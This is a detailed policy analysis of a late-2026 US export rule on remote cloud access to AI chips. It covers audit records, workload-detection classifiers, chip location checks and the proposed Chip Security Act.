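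BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network wasn't subject to the export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It reasoned that the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't lawfully buy H100s could therefore usually rent them in Malaysia. The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop companies from getting around the chip restrictions this way, according to BIS (2026).

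Papers from before that date describe a different legal situation. Avellar and Grunewald wrote that, as of July 2026, the export rules did not directly regulate cloud access. They present audits of cloud companies as a tool for possible future rules, but those audits would be useful to BIS now.

### The November 2026 rule

An exporter now needs a license to send AI chips to a data center if it knows that the data center gives, or will give, restricted companies access to chips with a combined TPP of more than 12 million. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of about two dozen countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. The same headquarters test applies to buyers of chips.

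Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the customer test more broadly, as including companies located in a restricted country or owned or controlled from one. A careful provider would record each customer's location, owners and headquarters so that it can apply either version of the test.

The threshold is low. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) translates it into hardware:

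| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| GB200 NVL72 rack (72 B200s) | 2,592,000 | 5 |

For comparison, the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a license.

BIS adds up the chips across "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Take a restricted company that rents 600 H100s at one site and 300 at another:

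Site 1: 600 × 15,832 ≈ 9.5 million TPP
Site 2: 300 × 15,832 ≈ 4.7 million TPP
Together: 900 × 15,832 ≈ 14.2 million TPP

Neither site exceeds the threshold alone, but together they exceed it by more than 2 million. If the sites are linked, the exporter needs a license.

A digital link is enough, and nearly every pair of sites that one cloud company owns has some network connection, so the auditor has to find out whether the sites work as one. The scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines, is a good thing to check. If it can place the same customer's job at either site, the auditor should count the two sites together. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves restricted customers from the rest.

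It is less clear whether BIS applies the threshold to each restricted company or to all of them combined. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes access for "a" restricted company, while WilmerHale refers to companies within the rule's scope in the plural. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s at the same site, each has 6.3 million TPP and the total is 12.7 million. Until BIS clarifies this, a provider should calculate both figures and apply the threshold to the total.

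The rule covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so, according to the National Law Review, its terms do not cover chips in American data centers. A Shenzhen company that loses access to its 900 H100s in Johor could try to rent the same number in Virginia.

### What providers and sellers must know about the renter

The chip seller must obtain information about the data center's own KYC checks and be able to show it to BIS. If the data center won't or can't provide enough, under the rule this is a red flag that "presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'" unless the seller resolves it first. This wording makes a refusal both a red flag and a presumption of knowledge, which settles most of the disagreement among the law firms over which it is.

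Those checks must include direct and indirect ownership, so that a restricted company can't avoid the rule by spinning off a subsidiary. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds that the data center must identify the technologies, end uses and access arrangements involved. The rule also covers an unrestricted customer that trains or helps train a model for a restricted company, or supplies one to it. A Singapore start-up with Singaporean owners could therefore trigger the license requirement if a restricted company receives its model.

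The provider has to keep checking after the chips arrive. If it later starts serving restricted companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a license, even if the chips' current owner had no part in the original sale. Providers that were already serving such customers have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to get a license if they want to continue.

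The rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as the programs that rank products in an online shop or posts on social media. The supplier has to tell BIS who the customer is, how much TPP it gets and what checks the supplier made. A system that generates new text, images or software doesn't qualify, even if it also makes recommendations. Katten points out that the rule's preamble seems to contradict the exception, because it says operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a license.

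The exception would be hard to verify in any case, because it requires the customer to use the computing power exclusively for recommendations. A social media company could rank posts during the day and train a chatbot on the same chips at night, and its allocation and billing records would look the same as those of a company that only ranked posts.

### An older test and a dispute over authority

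BIS also says that an October 2023 rule already covered some rentals. On its reading, exporters have needed a license since then if a restricted company bought the chips or had remote use of more than 50% of a data center's computing power.

This older test has no minimum size, so it can cover rentals below 12 million TPP. A Chinese company that rents 600 H100s in a data center with 10,000 uses 6% of the site and triggers neither test. At a site with 1,000 H100s, the same rental is 60% of the total and triggers the older test. An auditor therefore needs to know how many chips the site has and how many each customer rents.

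National Law Review calls BIS's position retroactive, and Morrison Foerster describes its claims about past deployments as contestable. BIS wants companies that broke the older rule to report themselves. This could make verification harder, because a provider that hands over its allocation logs since 2023 may be giving BIS evidence against itself. BIS would probably get fuller records if it promised leniency to providers that had relied on its earlier advice.

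Lawyers also dispute whether BIS has the power to regulate rentals at all. The Export Control Reform Act lets it regulate exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. A rack that stays in the same hall, under the same owner, hasn't been transferred in any ordinary sense. BIS had backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it explicit power over cloud access, and WilmerHale infers from this that BIS thought it needed the new law. The House passed the bill in mid-January 2026, according to *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026), but it has not become law.

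BIS has a stronger legal case when an exporter ships new chips knowing who will rent them, because there is an export to license. Its case is weakest when the chips arrived years ago and their owner takes on a new tenant. WilmerHale notes that the 90-day provision doesn't identify which prohibition such a data center would violate.

Even if a court struck down part of the rule, BIS could still regulate many rentals through export licenses, so the work of setting up audits would still be useful. Avellar and Grunewald say BIS can already make limits on cloud access a condition of an export license, and most buyers in Malaysia now need a license.

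### What the records can show

Cloud companies already keep most of the necessary records because they need them to bill customers and fix faults. They usually bill by the accelerator-hour, which is one AI chip for one hour.

| Record | Question it answers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Customer file | Which company signed the contract, and who owns it? | The company may be renting for someone else |
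| Payments | Whose money pays for the chips? | Another company can pay on the customer's behalf |
| Logins and network addresses | Where do users connect from? | A VPN shows a different place |
| Cluster allocation log | Which chips could the customer use, and when? | Reserved chips may sit idle |
| Billed accelerator-hours | How much chip time did the customer pay for? | Free credits and flat fees break the link to use |
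| Utilization | How hard did the chips work? | Different tools measure different things |
| Power | Were the chips working at all? | A meter can't identify the customer |

Identity records are more useful together than separately. A Singapore company might pay from a Hong Kong bank account while its engineers log in from Shenzhen. Each fact alone has innocent explanations, since companies can bank abroad and engineers travel, but a provider that sees both should ask who the work is for before it extends the contract.

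The allocation log is the most important record for the 12-million threshold. The rule limits access to computing power, so a customer that reserves 900 H100s and leaves half idle still has access to all 900.

### Capacity and cumulative compute

TPP measures capacity, or how fast a customer's chips could work at a given moment. A verifier might instead want to know how much work they did over a month, which researchers call cumulative compute and measure in floating-point operations (FLOP). Avellar and Grunewald give this formula:

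FLOP = peak operations per second × utilization × seconds × number of chips

An H100 has a peak of 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which is its TPP divided by 16. If a customer runs 600 of them for 30 days (2,592,000 seconds) at 40% utilization:

989.5 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 600 ≈ 6 × 10²³ operations

Utilization here means the share of the chip's peak arithmetic speed that the customer achieved. Nvidia's standard utilization counter instead measures the share of time in which the chip was running any program. A chip can show 95% on that counter while running at 40% of its peak arithmetic speed. An auditor who put 95% into the formula would get about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice the true figure.

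The provider also has to state the precision, because with 8-bit numbers the peak speed doubles and so does the result.

Capacity and cumulative compute can rank the same two customers in opposite orders:

| Customer | Capacity | Operations at 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 600 H100s for 30 days | 9.5 million TPP | 6.2 × 10²³ |
| 10,000 H100s for one day | 158 million TPP | 3.4 × 10²³ |

The customer with 10,000 chips has 13 times as many as BIS's threshold allows but does only about half as much work. A capacity limit suits a rule meant to prevent big clusters, and is easier to verify because it doesn't depend on utilization. But it ignores how long the chips run, so a restricted company with 757 H100s, the most the threshold allows, could do more than 9 × 10²⁴ operations a year at 40% utilization without triggering the November rule.

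That is still far less than the biggest training runs need. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The customer with 600 chips would need more than 13 years to perform that many.

Checking capacity requires the provider to report the highest number of chips a customer could use at any one time, because an average can hide a violation. If a restricted company has 400 H100s for the first half of a month and 1,100 for the second half, its average is 750, or 11.9 million TPP, but it had access to 17.4 million TPP for two weeks.

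Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers report cumulative compute twice a year. Twice a year is too infrequent for tracking capacity, because a customer could rent thousands of chips in January and leave long before the July report. Monthly reports of each customer's peak capacity would take little extra work, since most providers already bill monthly.

### Reconciling allocation, billing and telemetry

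Telemetry is the data that chips and servers report about their own operation, such as utilization, temperature and power draw. An auditor can check this data against the allocation log and the invoices, because the same chip-hours should appear in all three.

Avellar and Grunewald start from the records of each customer. It is safer to start from the chips, because a provider can leave a customer off its list more easily than it can explain away a rack of working machines. At the Johor site, an audit of one month could go like this:

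1. The auditor takes the list of 10,000 serial numbers from the seller or the chip registry and multiplies by 720 hours, which gives 7.2 million chip-hours to account for.
2. The provider assigns every chip-hour to a customer, its own use, idle time or repairs.
3. The auditor groups customers that share an ultimate parent, a bank account or administrators, and finds each group's peak capacity across linked sites.
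4. She compares the allocated hours with the invoices, and a sample of invoices with the bank's records of what customers paid.
5. She compares both with the telemetry, and the telemetry with an electricity meter that the provider doesn't control.
6. The provider explains each discrepancy, and the auditor tests a few of the explanations, for example by calling the customer.

The result might look like this:

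| Entry in the allocation log | Chips | Chip-hours allocated | Chip-hours billed | Chip-hours active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, Singapore | 600 | 432,000 | 432,000 | 410,000 |
| Other customers | 8,000 | 5,760,000 | 5,760,000 | 5,100,000 |
| Provider's own use | 400 | 288,000 | 0 | 150,000 |
| Idle or under repair | 1,000 | 720,000 | 0 | 576,000 |

Company A's figures agree well enough, but the chips in the last row, which the provider lists as idle, were active for a total of 576,000 hours, the equivalent of 800 chips running all month. Those 800 chips have a combined TPP of 12.7 million, so if a restricted company was using them, the supplier or operator needed a license.

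This pattern could be innocent if the provider was testing new servers or the log was slow to record new customers. It would also appear if a customer paid outside the billing system, so the auditor should ask for the test records and a list of the accounts that logged in to those servers.

An electricity meter can help if the provider has altered the telemetry. At full load, 800 H100s draw about 560 kilowatts, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers. That would be noticeable on a meter for one hall but is easy to miss in the bill for a whole site whose chips can draw 7 megawatts, which is a good reason to meter each hall.

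### Recognizing a training run

Billing records don't show whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one (inference). Training tends to produce a different pattern in a chip's power draw and memory use than inference does, and two projects from 2026 tested how reliably software can recognize it.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that separates training from other work using nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, taken once a second. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine chip models. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It detected 98.9% of the training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other runs.

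At those rates, a provider with 1,000 rented clusters, 100 of them training models, could expect about 99 correct flags and 28 false ones. An auditor could follow up each false flag with a phone call.

The results were worse when the researchers disguised training as other work. They developed 20 families of disguises and tested each on a classifier that was not trained on it. Average accuracy was 92.2%, but on the hardest cases it ranged from 43% to 87%, so a monitor could miss more than half of the hidden training. For disguises that used several chips at once, the detection rate was at least 99.6%. That is encouraging because large training runs need many chips, but the largest test used eight chips, and BIS's threshold is 758 H100s.

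These figures all assume that the readings are genuine. That is reasonable when an honest provider monitors its tenants, because the provider controls the server and the tenant doesn't. If the provider itself is the suspect, Rahman and Tajdari say the chips would need hardware protection against false readings. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Saleh K. (2026) likewise says that current chips offer little telemetry that a verifier can trust if a capable operator has modified them.

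A sensor outside the chip avoids this problem. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used an electric current probe on the power supply of a single H200 to record 930 five-second traces. Software separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Its macro-averaged F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and weights the three classes equally, was 0.955 out of 1. The paper also tested four ways of disguising training as inference. For three of them, a hardened detector caught at least 99% of the training without having been trained on that disguise.

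The operator can't alter what an outside probe measures, but someone has to install and guard the probe. Putting a probe on every chip in a 10,000-chip data center would be a big construction project. Putting one on each rack's power supply would be more practical, but each probe would then record dozens of chips at once, possibly working for different customers, and the experiment measured only one chip. This method is therefore unlikely to be ready for whole data centers within a year, while the telemetry classifier could be, at least for honest providers.

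Workload recognition is also of limited use for the November rule, which limits how much computing power a restricted company can use, whether for training or inference. The auditor therefore first needs to know who the customer is. Recognizing training would then help her check what the customer has declared. If a company says it only runs a customer service chatbot but its 700 chips spend three months training, the provider should ask who the training is for. Neither classifier separates recommender systems from other AI models, so neither can verify that exception.

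### Resellers and split rentals

A company in Singapore that rents 1,000 H100s and sublets them to five others may appear in the provider's records as a single tenant. The rule covers such indirect access, but the provider can't see the five users unless the reseller identifies them. Katten recommends contracts that ban restricted use and resale and let the provider audit customers and cut them off. Resale is a normal part of the cloud business, so allowing it would be more realistic if the reseller has to keep the same records as the provider and open them to the same auditor.

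A front company is harder to detect than a reseller, because it can use the chips itself and hand over only the results. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) recommends asking who ultimately benefits from the computing as well as who signed the contract. Usage logs can't show who benefits, but the company's accounts might, for example if it spends $20 million a year on computing and has no product, no investors and one large client in Beijing.

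A restricted company can also stay below the threshold by splitting its rental among providers. If it rents 700 H100s from each of three providers, each sees only 11.1 million TPP, while the customer has 33.2 million in total. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information about suspicious customers, as American banks do to detect fraud. Competitors may be reluctant to exchange customer lists, but they could instead report to BIS every restricted customer that rents more than, say, 2 million TPP, and BIS would add up the figures.

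The three rentals might not break the rule, because BIS adds up capacity only across linked data centers. The sites arguably work as a unified whole if the customer connects them to train one model, but probably don't if it runs a separate service at each. BIS could close this gap by counting all the capacity a restricted company rents, at any location.

### Logs the provider controls, or can't see

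The provider writes most of these records and can edit them. An easy precaution is to have it send the auditor a hash of each day's log that evening, which would expose any later change. The hash reveals nothing about the customers, so the provider has little reason to object. Hashing doesn't detect false entries made before the hash is sent, so the auditor still needs evidence from outsiders, such as records from the electricity company and banks, and the customers' copies of their invoices.

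Some customers rent "bare metal", meaning they get the whole server and install their own operating system. The customer then controls any readings from software inside the server, so the provider can no longer rely on them. This breaks the assumption behind Rahman and Tajdari's results for cloud tenants. But the provider still knows which servers it handed over, for how long and at what price, and can measure their power use from outside. Bare-metal rental therefore makes it hard to verify cumulative compute or recognize training, but it hardly affects the capacity test that BIS chose. That choice helps because large customers often rent bare metal.

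Customers will object to sharing records, sometimes for good reasons. An AI company's allocation log could reveal to a competitor when it is training its next model and how large the model might be. But the auditor doesn't need to see any data or models, and Rahman and Tajdari's readings contain none. She could report to BIS only the names and totals of restricted customers, plus a single combined figure for everyone else. To check that the other customers are really unrestricted, she would still have to see their files herself, so she needs a duty of confidentiality that customers trust.

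These records also have no common format. One provider might bill by the chip-hour, another by the hour for an eight-chip server, and another by the month for a whole cluster. An auditor who mistook server-hours for chip-hours could be wrong by a factor of eight. Comparing providers takes only about ten fields: customer, ultimate parent, site, linked sites, chip model, number of chips, start time, end time, hours billed and energy used. BIS could publish a template with these fields in a few weeks, and first ask data centers that apply for a license before the February deadline to fill it in.

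### The conditions for H200 sales to China

BIS included checks on remote users in its January 2026 rule on sales to China, ten months before the general rule. The rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), lets exporters apply for case-by-case review of chips such as the H200 if they certify a list of conditions. Sales to China, measured in TPP, may not exceed half of what American customers have received, and they may not delay American orders. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment to confirm the chips' performance. The other conditions concern who will use the chips.

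| | H200 sales to China, January 2026 | Remote access, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | China or Macau | Any data center outside the United States |
| Size of rental covered | Any | More than 12 million TPP |
| Remote users | The applicant lists those from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran | The supplier obtains the data center's KYC information |
| Users it bars outright | Military and intelligence users, and companies on certain restricted lists | None, but large access for restricted companies needs a license |
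| When the check happens | With the license application | Before shipment, and again if the use changes |
| Trained models | The cloud provider may not pass them to undisclosed users without permission | Covers customers that supply models to restricted companies |

The January conditions are stricter about small users. If a barred military institute wants to rent eight H200s in Shanghai, the rental is too small to meet the November threshold, but the January rule forbids it. BIS also gets a list of names, which it can compare with intelligence that no cloud company has. BIS expected about 100 additional applications a year, few enough for officials to read every list.

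But the list contains only the users the buyer intended to serve when it applied. Cloud customers change every week, and the published conditions don't require regular updates. BIS says it will routinely confirm the certifications by any method it considers appropriate, so it could ask for the current customer list and allocation log every month. BIS should write this monthly requirement into each license, because a Chinese data center has little reason to cooperate once it has the chips.

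The condition on trained models is the hardest to verify. A model's weights, the numbers set during training, are stored as a file. For a model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each, the file is 140 gigabytes, which a customer could copy over a fast connection in minutes. A network log would show an outgoing transfer of 140 gigabytes, but not whether the data was model weights or something else, such as video.

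The two rules also treat the same Chinese company differently depending on where it wants its chips and whether it buys or rents them. If it applies to buy H200s for a data center in Shanghai, BIS reviews the application case by case, but if it wants to buy the same chips for Johor, BIS presumes that it will refuse. If it wants to rent them in Johor above the threshold, BIS again reviews case by case. A company that expects to be refused a purchase therefore has a reason to have someone else buy the chips and rent them to it. The auditor in Johor should check who paid for the chips as well as who is logging in.

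## A twelve-month plan for combining the checks

Usage logs can show who rents a chip only after somebody has confirmed that the chip exists and where it is, so the checks have to be combined. Avellar and Grunewald recommend measuring network delay continuously as a first check, using video from time to time to confirm the results, and inspecting when an export is high-risk or something looks wrong. How soon BIS could put these layers in place depends on how ready each check is.

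### How ready the checks are

Avellar and Grunewald rate ten mechanisms:

| Mechanism | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export document checks | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspections | Established | High | Invasive |
| Fixed-camera video | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Live video walkthroughs | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
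| Random return requests | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Network delay | Novel | High | Not invasive |
| Enhanced KYC checks | Established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audits of KYC files | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Line-of-business checks | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| Audits of cloud capacity | Novel | Medium | Relatively invasive |

"Established" means that someone already uses the check, or a close equivalent, for export control or in another field such as nuclear inspections. None of the ten checks gets the best rating in all three columns. For example, inspections are established and effective but invasive, while network delay is effective and unobtrusive but new.

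The ratings are judgments rather than test results. The access rating for network delay looks too favorable, because the owner has to install new firmware and let the chip's messages through the firewall.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms on a different scale, which runs from "currently deployable" through "near-term" and "requires R&D" to "speculative". It rates physical inspections and cloud billing records as currently deployable. It rates chip registries, customer checks by cloud companies and software-based network delay as near-term, and tamper-resistant tracking hardware and off-switches built into chips as requiring R&D.

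The two sets of ratings mostly agree, but they use "near-term" differently. Avellar and Grunewald use it to mean about a year, while Ansari uses it for mechanisms that need engineering work but no fundamental research, and that work could take longer. Ansari's ratings are also based on published papers, not experiments. On network delay, both works rely heavily on the same 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

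### What to do first

The schedule below combines steps from existing rules and published proposals, but no agency has adopted its order, dates or completion tests. The assumed start date is January 1, 2027.

**By the end of March: steps that need little new technology**

| Step | Who acts | What it depends on | Test of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require serial numbers and authorized sites in new licenses and monthly reports | BIS | Its licensing power and an approved form | BIS can match every serial number in one month's reports to a license or exception |
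| Compile a first chip list | BIS, chip designers and server makers | Past sales records | BIS can name the last known owner of 95 out of 100 randomly chosen chips |
| Recheck large customers | Exporters | A threshold for "large" | Every customer above it has a current file that traces its owners |
| Inspect the riskiest sites | BIS | The chip list and permission to enter | Inspectors have challenged a random sample of running chips at 20 sites |
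| Send attestation results for newer chips straight to BIS or an auditor | Nvidia and data centers | Fleet Intelligence | The recipient can list chips that have never answered |
| Measure signing times and error rates | Nvidia | Chips in its own cloud | BIS has both figures for each chip model |

**By the end of June: steps that need software or landmarks**

| Step | Who acts | What it depends on | Test of completion |
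|---|---|---|---|
| Release firmware for timed answers | Nvidia, then AMD | The March measurements | Honest chips pass at the agreed rate, and chips registered at false sites fail |
| Set up landmarks in Southeast Asia | Nvidia or a contractor | Good connections to local internet providers | Two landmarks can independently clear each test site |
| Open a registry to sellers and owners | BIS | A secure platform | It flags a planted duplicate serial number the same day |
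| Start return requests for Hopper chips | BIS and a few embassies | The registry, storage and test servers | Embassy staff spot replicas mixed in with real chips |
| Collect monthly cloud capacity reports | Cloud companies and BIS | A common template | Five companies can account for every chip-hour in a month |

**By the end of December: steps that need auditors or agreements**

| Step | Who acts | What it depends on | Test of completion |
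|---|---|---|---|
| Accredit auditors | BIS | Rules on fees and conflicts of interest | Auditors find servers that a cooperative owner has hidden |
| Agree on access abroad | Commerce and State departments, host governments | Negotiations and landlords' consent | An inspector enters a site in each main importing country within 48 hours of asking |
| Audit customer files and cloud records | Accredited auditors | Both steps above | BIS repeats 5% of the audits and reaches the same findings |
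| Act on failed location checks | BIS | Known error rates | Staff resolve or escalate every failure by a set deadline |

The chip list comes first because inspections, attestation and return requests all need it. It can start as a spreadsheet, and BIS can correct it as owners and inspectors report mistakes. Nvidia should measure the error rates of network-delay checks before BIS makes them mandatory, or BIS could spend its first months investigating compliant data centers.

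BIS should start on the access agreements first, although they are due last, because it controls neither the negotiations nor local law. These agreements are the most likely step to run late, followed by the firmware. If the firmware is late, BIS can do more inspections at sites that would have relied on network-delay checks. A delay in accrediting auditors would be harder to make up for, because BIS's own officers would have to make the extra visits.

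Each test requires a result because publishing a rule or finishing a program proves very little about whether the checks work. A certified auditor who has never been tested with a planted dummy server may still miss one in a real inspection.

### False alarms and the second check

Suppose BIS monitors 1,000 sites, 20 of which have diverted chips. A location check catches 90% of the diverters and wrongly flags 5% of the honest sites:

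20 × 0.90 = 18 true alarms
980 × 0.05 = 49 false alarms

Only 18 of the 67 flagged sites (27%) have diverted anything, so if BIS treated an alarm as proof, it would punish almost three honest owners for every guilty one. BIS can sensibly use alarms to choose where to look next.

BIS could then run a second check on the 67 sites. If the second check has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, it would flag about 16 of the 18 true alarms again (18 × 0.90) and only two or three of the 49 false ones (49 × 0.05). That would leave about 19 sites to inspect instead of 67, and about 87% of them would have diverted chips.

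The same calculation works with odds. Before any check, the odds that a site is a diverter are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. Each independent alarm multiplies the odds by 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, so they become 18 to 49 after one alarm and 324 to 49 after two.

BIS could instead run both checks on every site and follow up an alarm from either:

| Rule for following up | Diverters flagged | Honest sites flagged | Share of flagged sites that are diverters |
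|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 18 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 27% |
| Both of two independent checks | 16.2 | 2.5 | 87% |
| Either of two independent checks | 19.8 | 95.6 | 17% |
| Both checks, with identical mistakes | 18 | 49 | 27% |

If inspectors visit only sites that fail both checks, they will miss almost four diverters, while visiting every site that fails either check would miss almost none but send them to about 96 honest sites. A reasonable compromise is to visit sites that fail both checks first and include the others in later random inspections.

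The last row shows what happens if both checks use the same evidence. Suppose the first compares the seller's list with the data center's inventory, and the second compares it with the site names on the Fleet Intelligence dashboard. The operator supplies both the inventory and the site names. A dishonest operator who falsifies one will falsify the other and pass both checks, while an honest operator with a badly kept database will fail both, so the second check adds nothing.

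Sending a different inspector doesn't guarantee an independent check. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the company's auditors and then a Commerce Department officer saw some of the same dummy servers, four months apart. Attestation and network delay aren't fully independent checks either, because someone who extracts a chip's key can defeat both.

Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that most of their mechanisms depend to some degree on trusting the exporter or the chip owner. They expect the burdens that each check puts on evaders to add up when BIS combines them, but this happens only if evaders need a separate trick for each check. A good second check therefore uses evidence from someone other than the exporter or chip owner, such as an electricity company, a carrier or an inspector who starts the server from her own disk.

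### Licenses, contracts and laws

Most owners have no reason to volunteer for these checks, and diverters have a reason to refuse. There are three main ways to compel them:

| | License condition | Sales contract | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who imposes it | BIS | Nvidia or a server maker | Congress, with BIS writing the details |
| How soon it can start | With the next license | With the next order | Up to a year after enactment, under the bill now before Congress |
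| Whom it covers | Buyers whose chips need a license | Customers who sign | Potentially every exported AI chip |
| Penalty | Fines and loss of the license | No more chips or warranty service | The same penalties as for other export violations |
| Main weakness | Misses unlicensed sales and most chips already abroad | The seller can choose not to enforce it | Takes longest and may allow waivers |

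License conditions are the best place to start because BIS can impose them without waiting for anyone else, but BIS can also soften them out of public view. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department shared its proposed conditions for H200 sales to China with Nvidia. Nvidia then sought comments from Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, and its top lawyer, Tim Teter, summarized their edits for US agencies.

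It isn't clear whether Commerce accepted any of the edits. The department says it has long discussed conditions with license applicants, and buyers can help by pointing out conditions that won't work. But these buyers also had an interest in weaker checks, so BIS should publish its standard conditions.

Conditions also need enforcement. Khaleej Times cites a Reuters report that a Chinese university with deep ties to the military bought H200s in October despite being on a US export blacklist. If that is right, the January rule's ban on military users did not stop the sale.

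Contracts can cover sales that need no license, as Nvidia's new requirement for neoclouds does. BIS could require sellers to put the same terms in every resale contract, so a buyer that broke them would risk government penalties as well as losing its supplier.

### The Chip Security Act

A statute would apply the same duty to every chip designer and exporter. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the leading proposal, the Chip Security Act, in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*.

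By November, the Senate had included it in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on December 3, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to put it in the final bill. Two related measures that would restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China are going into the bill with it.

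The Act is therefore likely to become law, but both chambers still have to pass the defense bill, as they have every year for half a century, and the president has to sign it. As of November, the administration had not endorsed the chip measures, and Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks* describes a potential showdown between Congress and President Trump. In 2025, Nvidia led a successful campaign, with White House support, to remove a similar measure from that year's defense bill.

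Negotiators had not released the final text when Eastland wrote, but her sources said the three bills had changed very little. The details here come from *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a version that Huizenga (2026) filed for the House defense bill in June. The dates assume that the president signs on December 31, 2026.

| Deadline | Date | What the Commerce Department must or may do |
|---|---|---|
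| 210 days | July 29, 2027 | Tell Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | September 27, 2027 | Propose regulations |
| One year | December 31, 2027 | Issue the final rule and require a mechanism on exported chips |
| Two years | December 31, 2028 | Report on possible improvements, then again in each of the next three years |
| Two years after an assessment | As late as December 31, 2030, for the first one | It may require the improvements |

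The required "chip security mechanism" can be periodic inspections or inventories, periodic statements from a reliable company that keeps control of the chips, network-delay checks, or another method that Commerce finds convincing. It does not have to be a tracker. Commerce can require different mechanisms for different regions and companies. For example, a data center in Johor might have to answer timed challenges, while an American company's site in Sydney might only have to certify its inventory.

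Huizenga's text would also let Commerce keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and demand the information needed for it from anyone who designs, sells, distributes or guards the chips. This would give a registry a clearer legal basis than it has now. Commerce could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and other conditions were met, but it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

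The bill's deadline has lengthened and its requirements have loosened since 2025. The original required a mechanism within 180 days, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) replaces that deadline with one year. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the original with the March 2026 committee text and objects that inspections are only "periodic", which doesn't require surprise visits. Rehman admits to having no legal experience, but the point is sound, because an owner who knows the inspection date can borrow servers for the day.

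The June text weakens the bill further. The committee's version said the final rule would require reports to BIS when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was where it should be. The June text says only that the rule "may include" such reports. BIS should require them anyway, because a failed check is of little use if BIS doesn't hear about it.

Even on the fastest schedule, the Act's requirement might not take effect until the twelve-month plan ends. BIS should therefore use license conditions in 2027, then use the Act to extend the successful checks to other sales.

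### Security, "backdoors" and lost sales

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this".

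Foster has an interest in the bill, and Nvidia put nothing in writing. But Nvidia's new requirement for neoclouds makes it hard for the company to argue that tracking is impossible. It is fairer to call tracking untested, since nobody has published its error rates for AI chips. That is a reason to measure them before setting penalties.

A more serious objection is that tracking software could give hackers a new way to break in. Any program that exchanges messages over a network can contain mistakes, and a flaw in firmware that runs on every Nvidia chip would be valuable to an attacker. Designers can reduce the risk by having the chip open connections only to a short list of landmarks, accept nothing from them except a random number, and keep the location code separate from customers' data. Avellar and Grunewald also call for a limited interface between the part that answers challenges and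 the rest of the chip.

In this dispute, "backdoor" can mean a hidden way to read a chip's data or control the chip, but it can also mean any feature that lets a foreign government learn where the chip is. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors or kill switches and should not have them, because hackers could exploit them.

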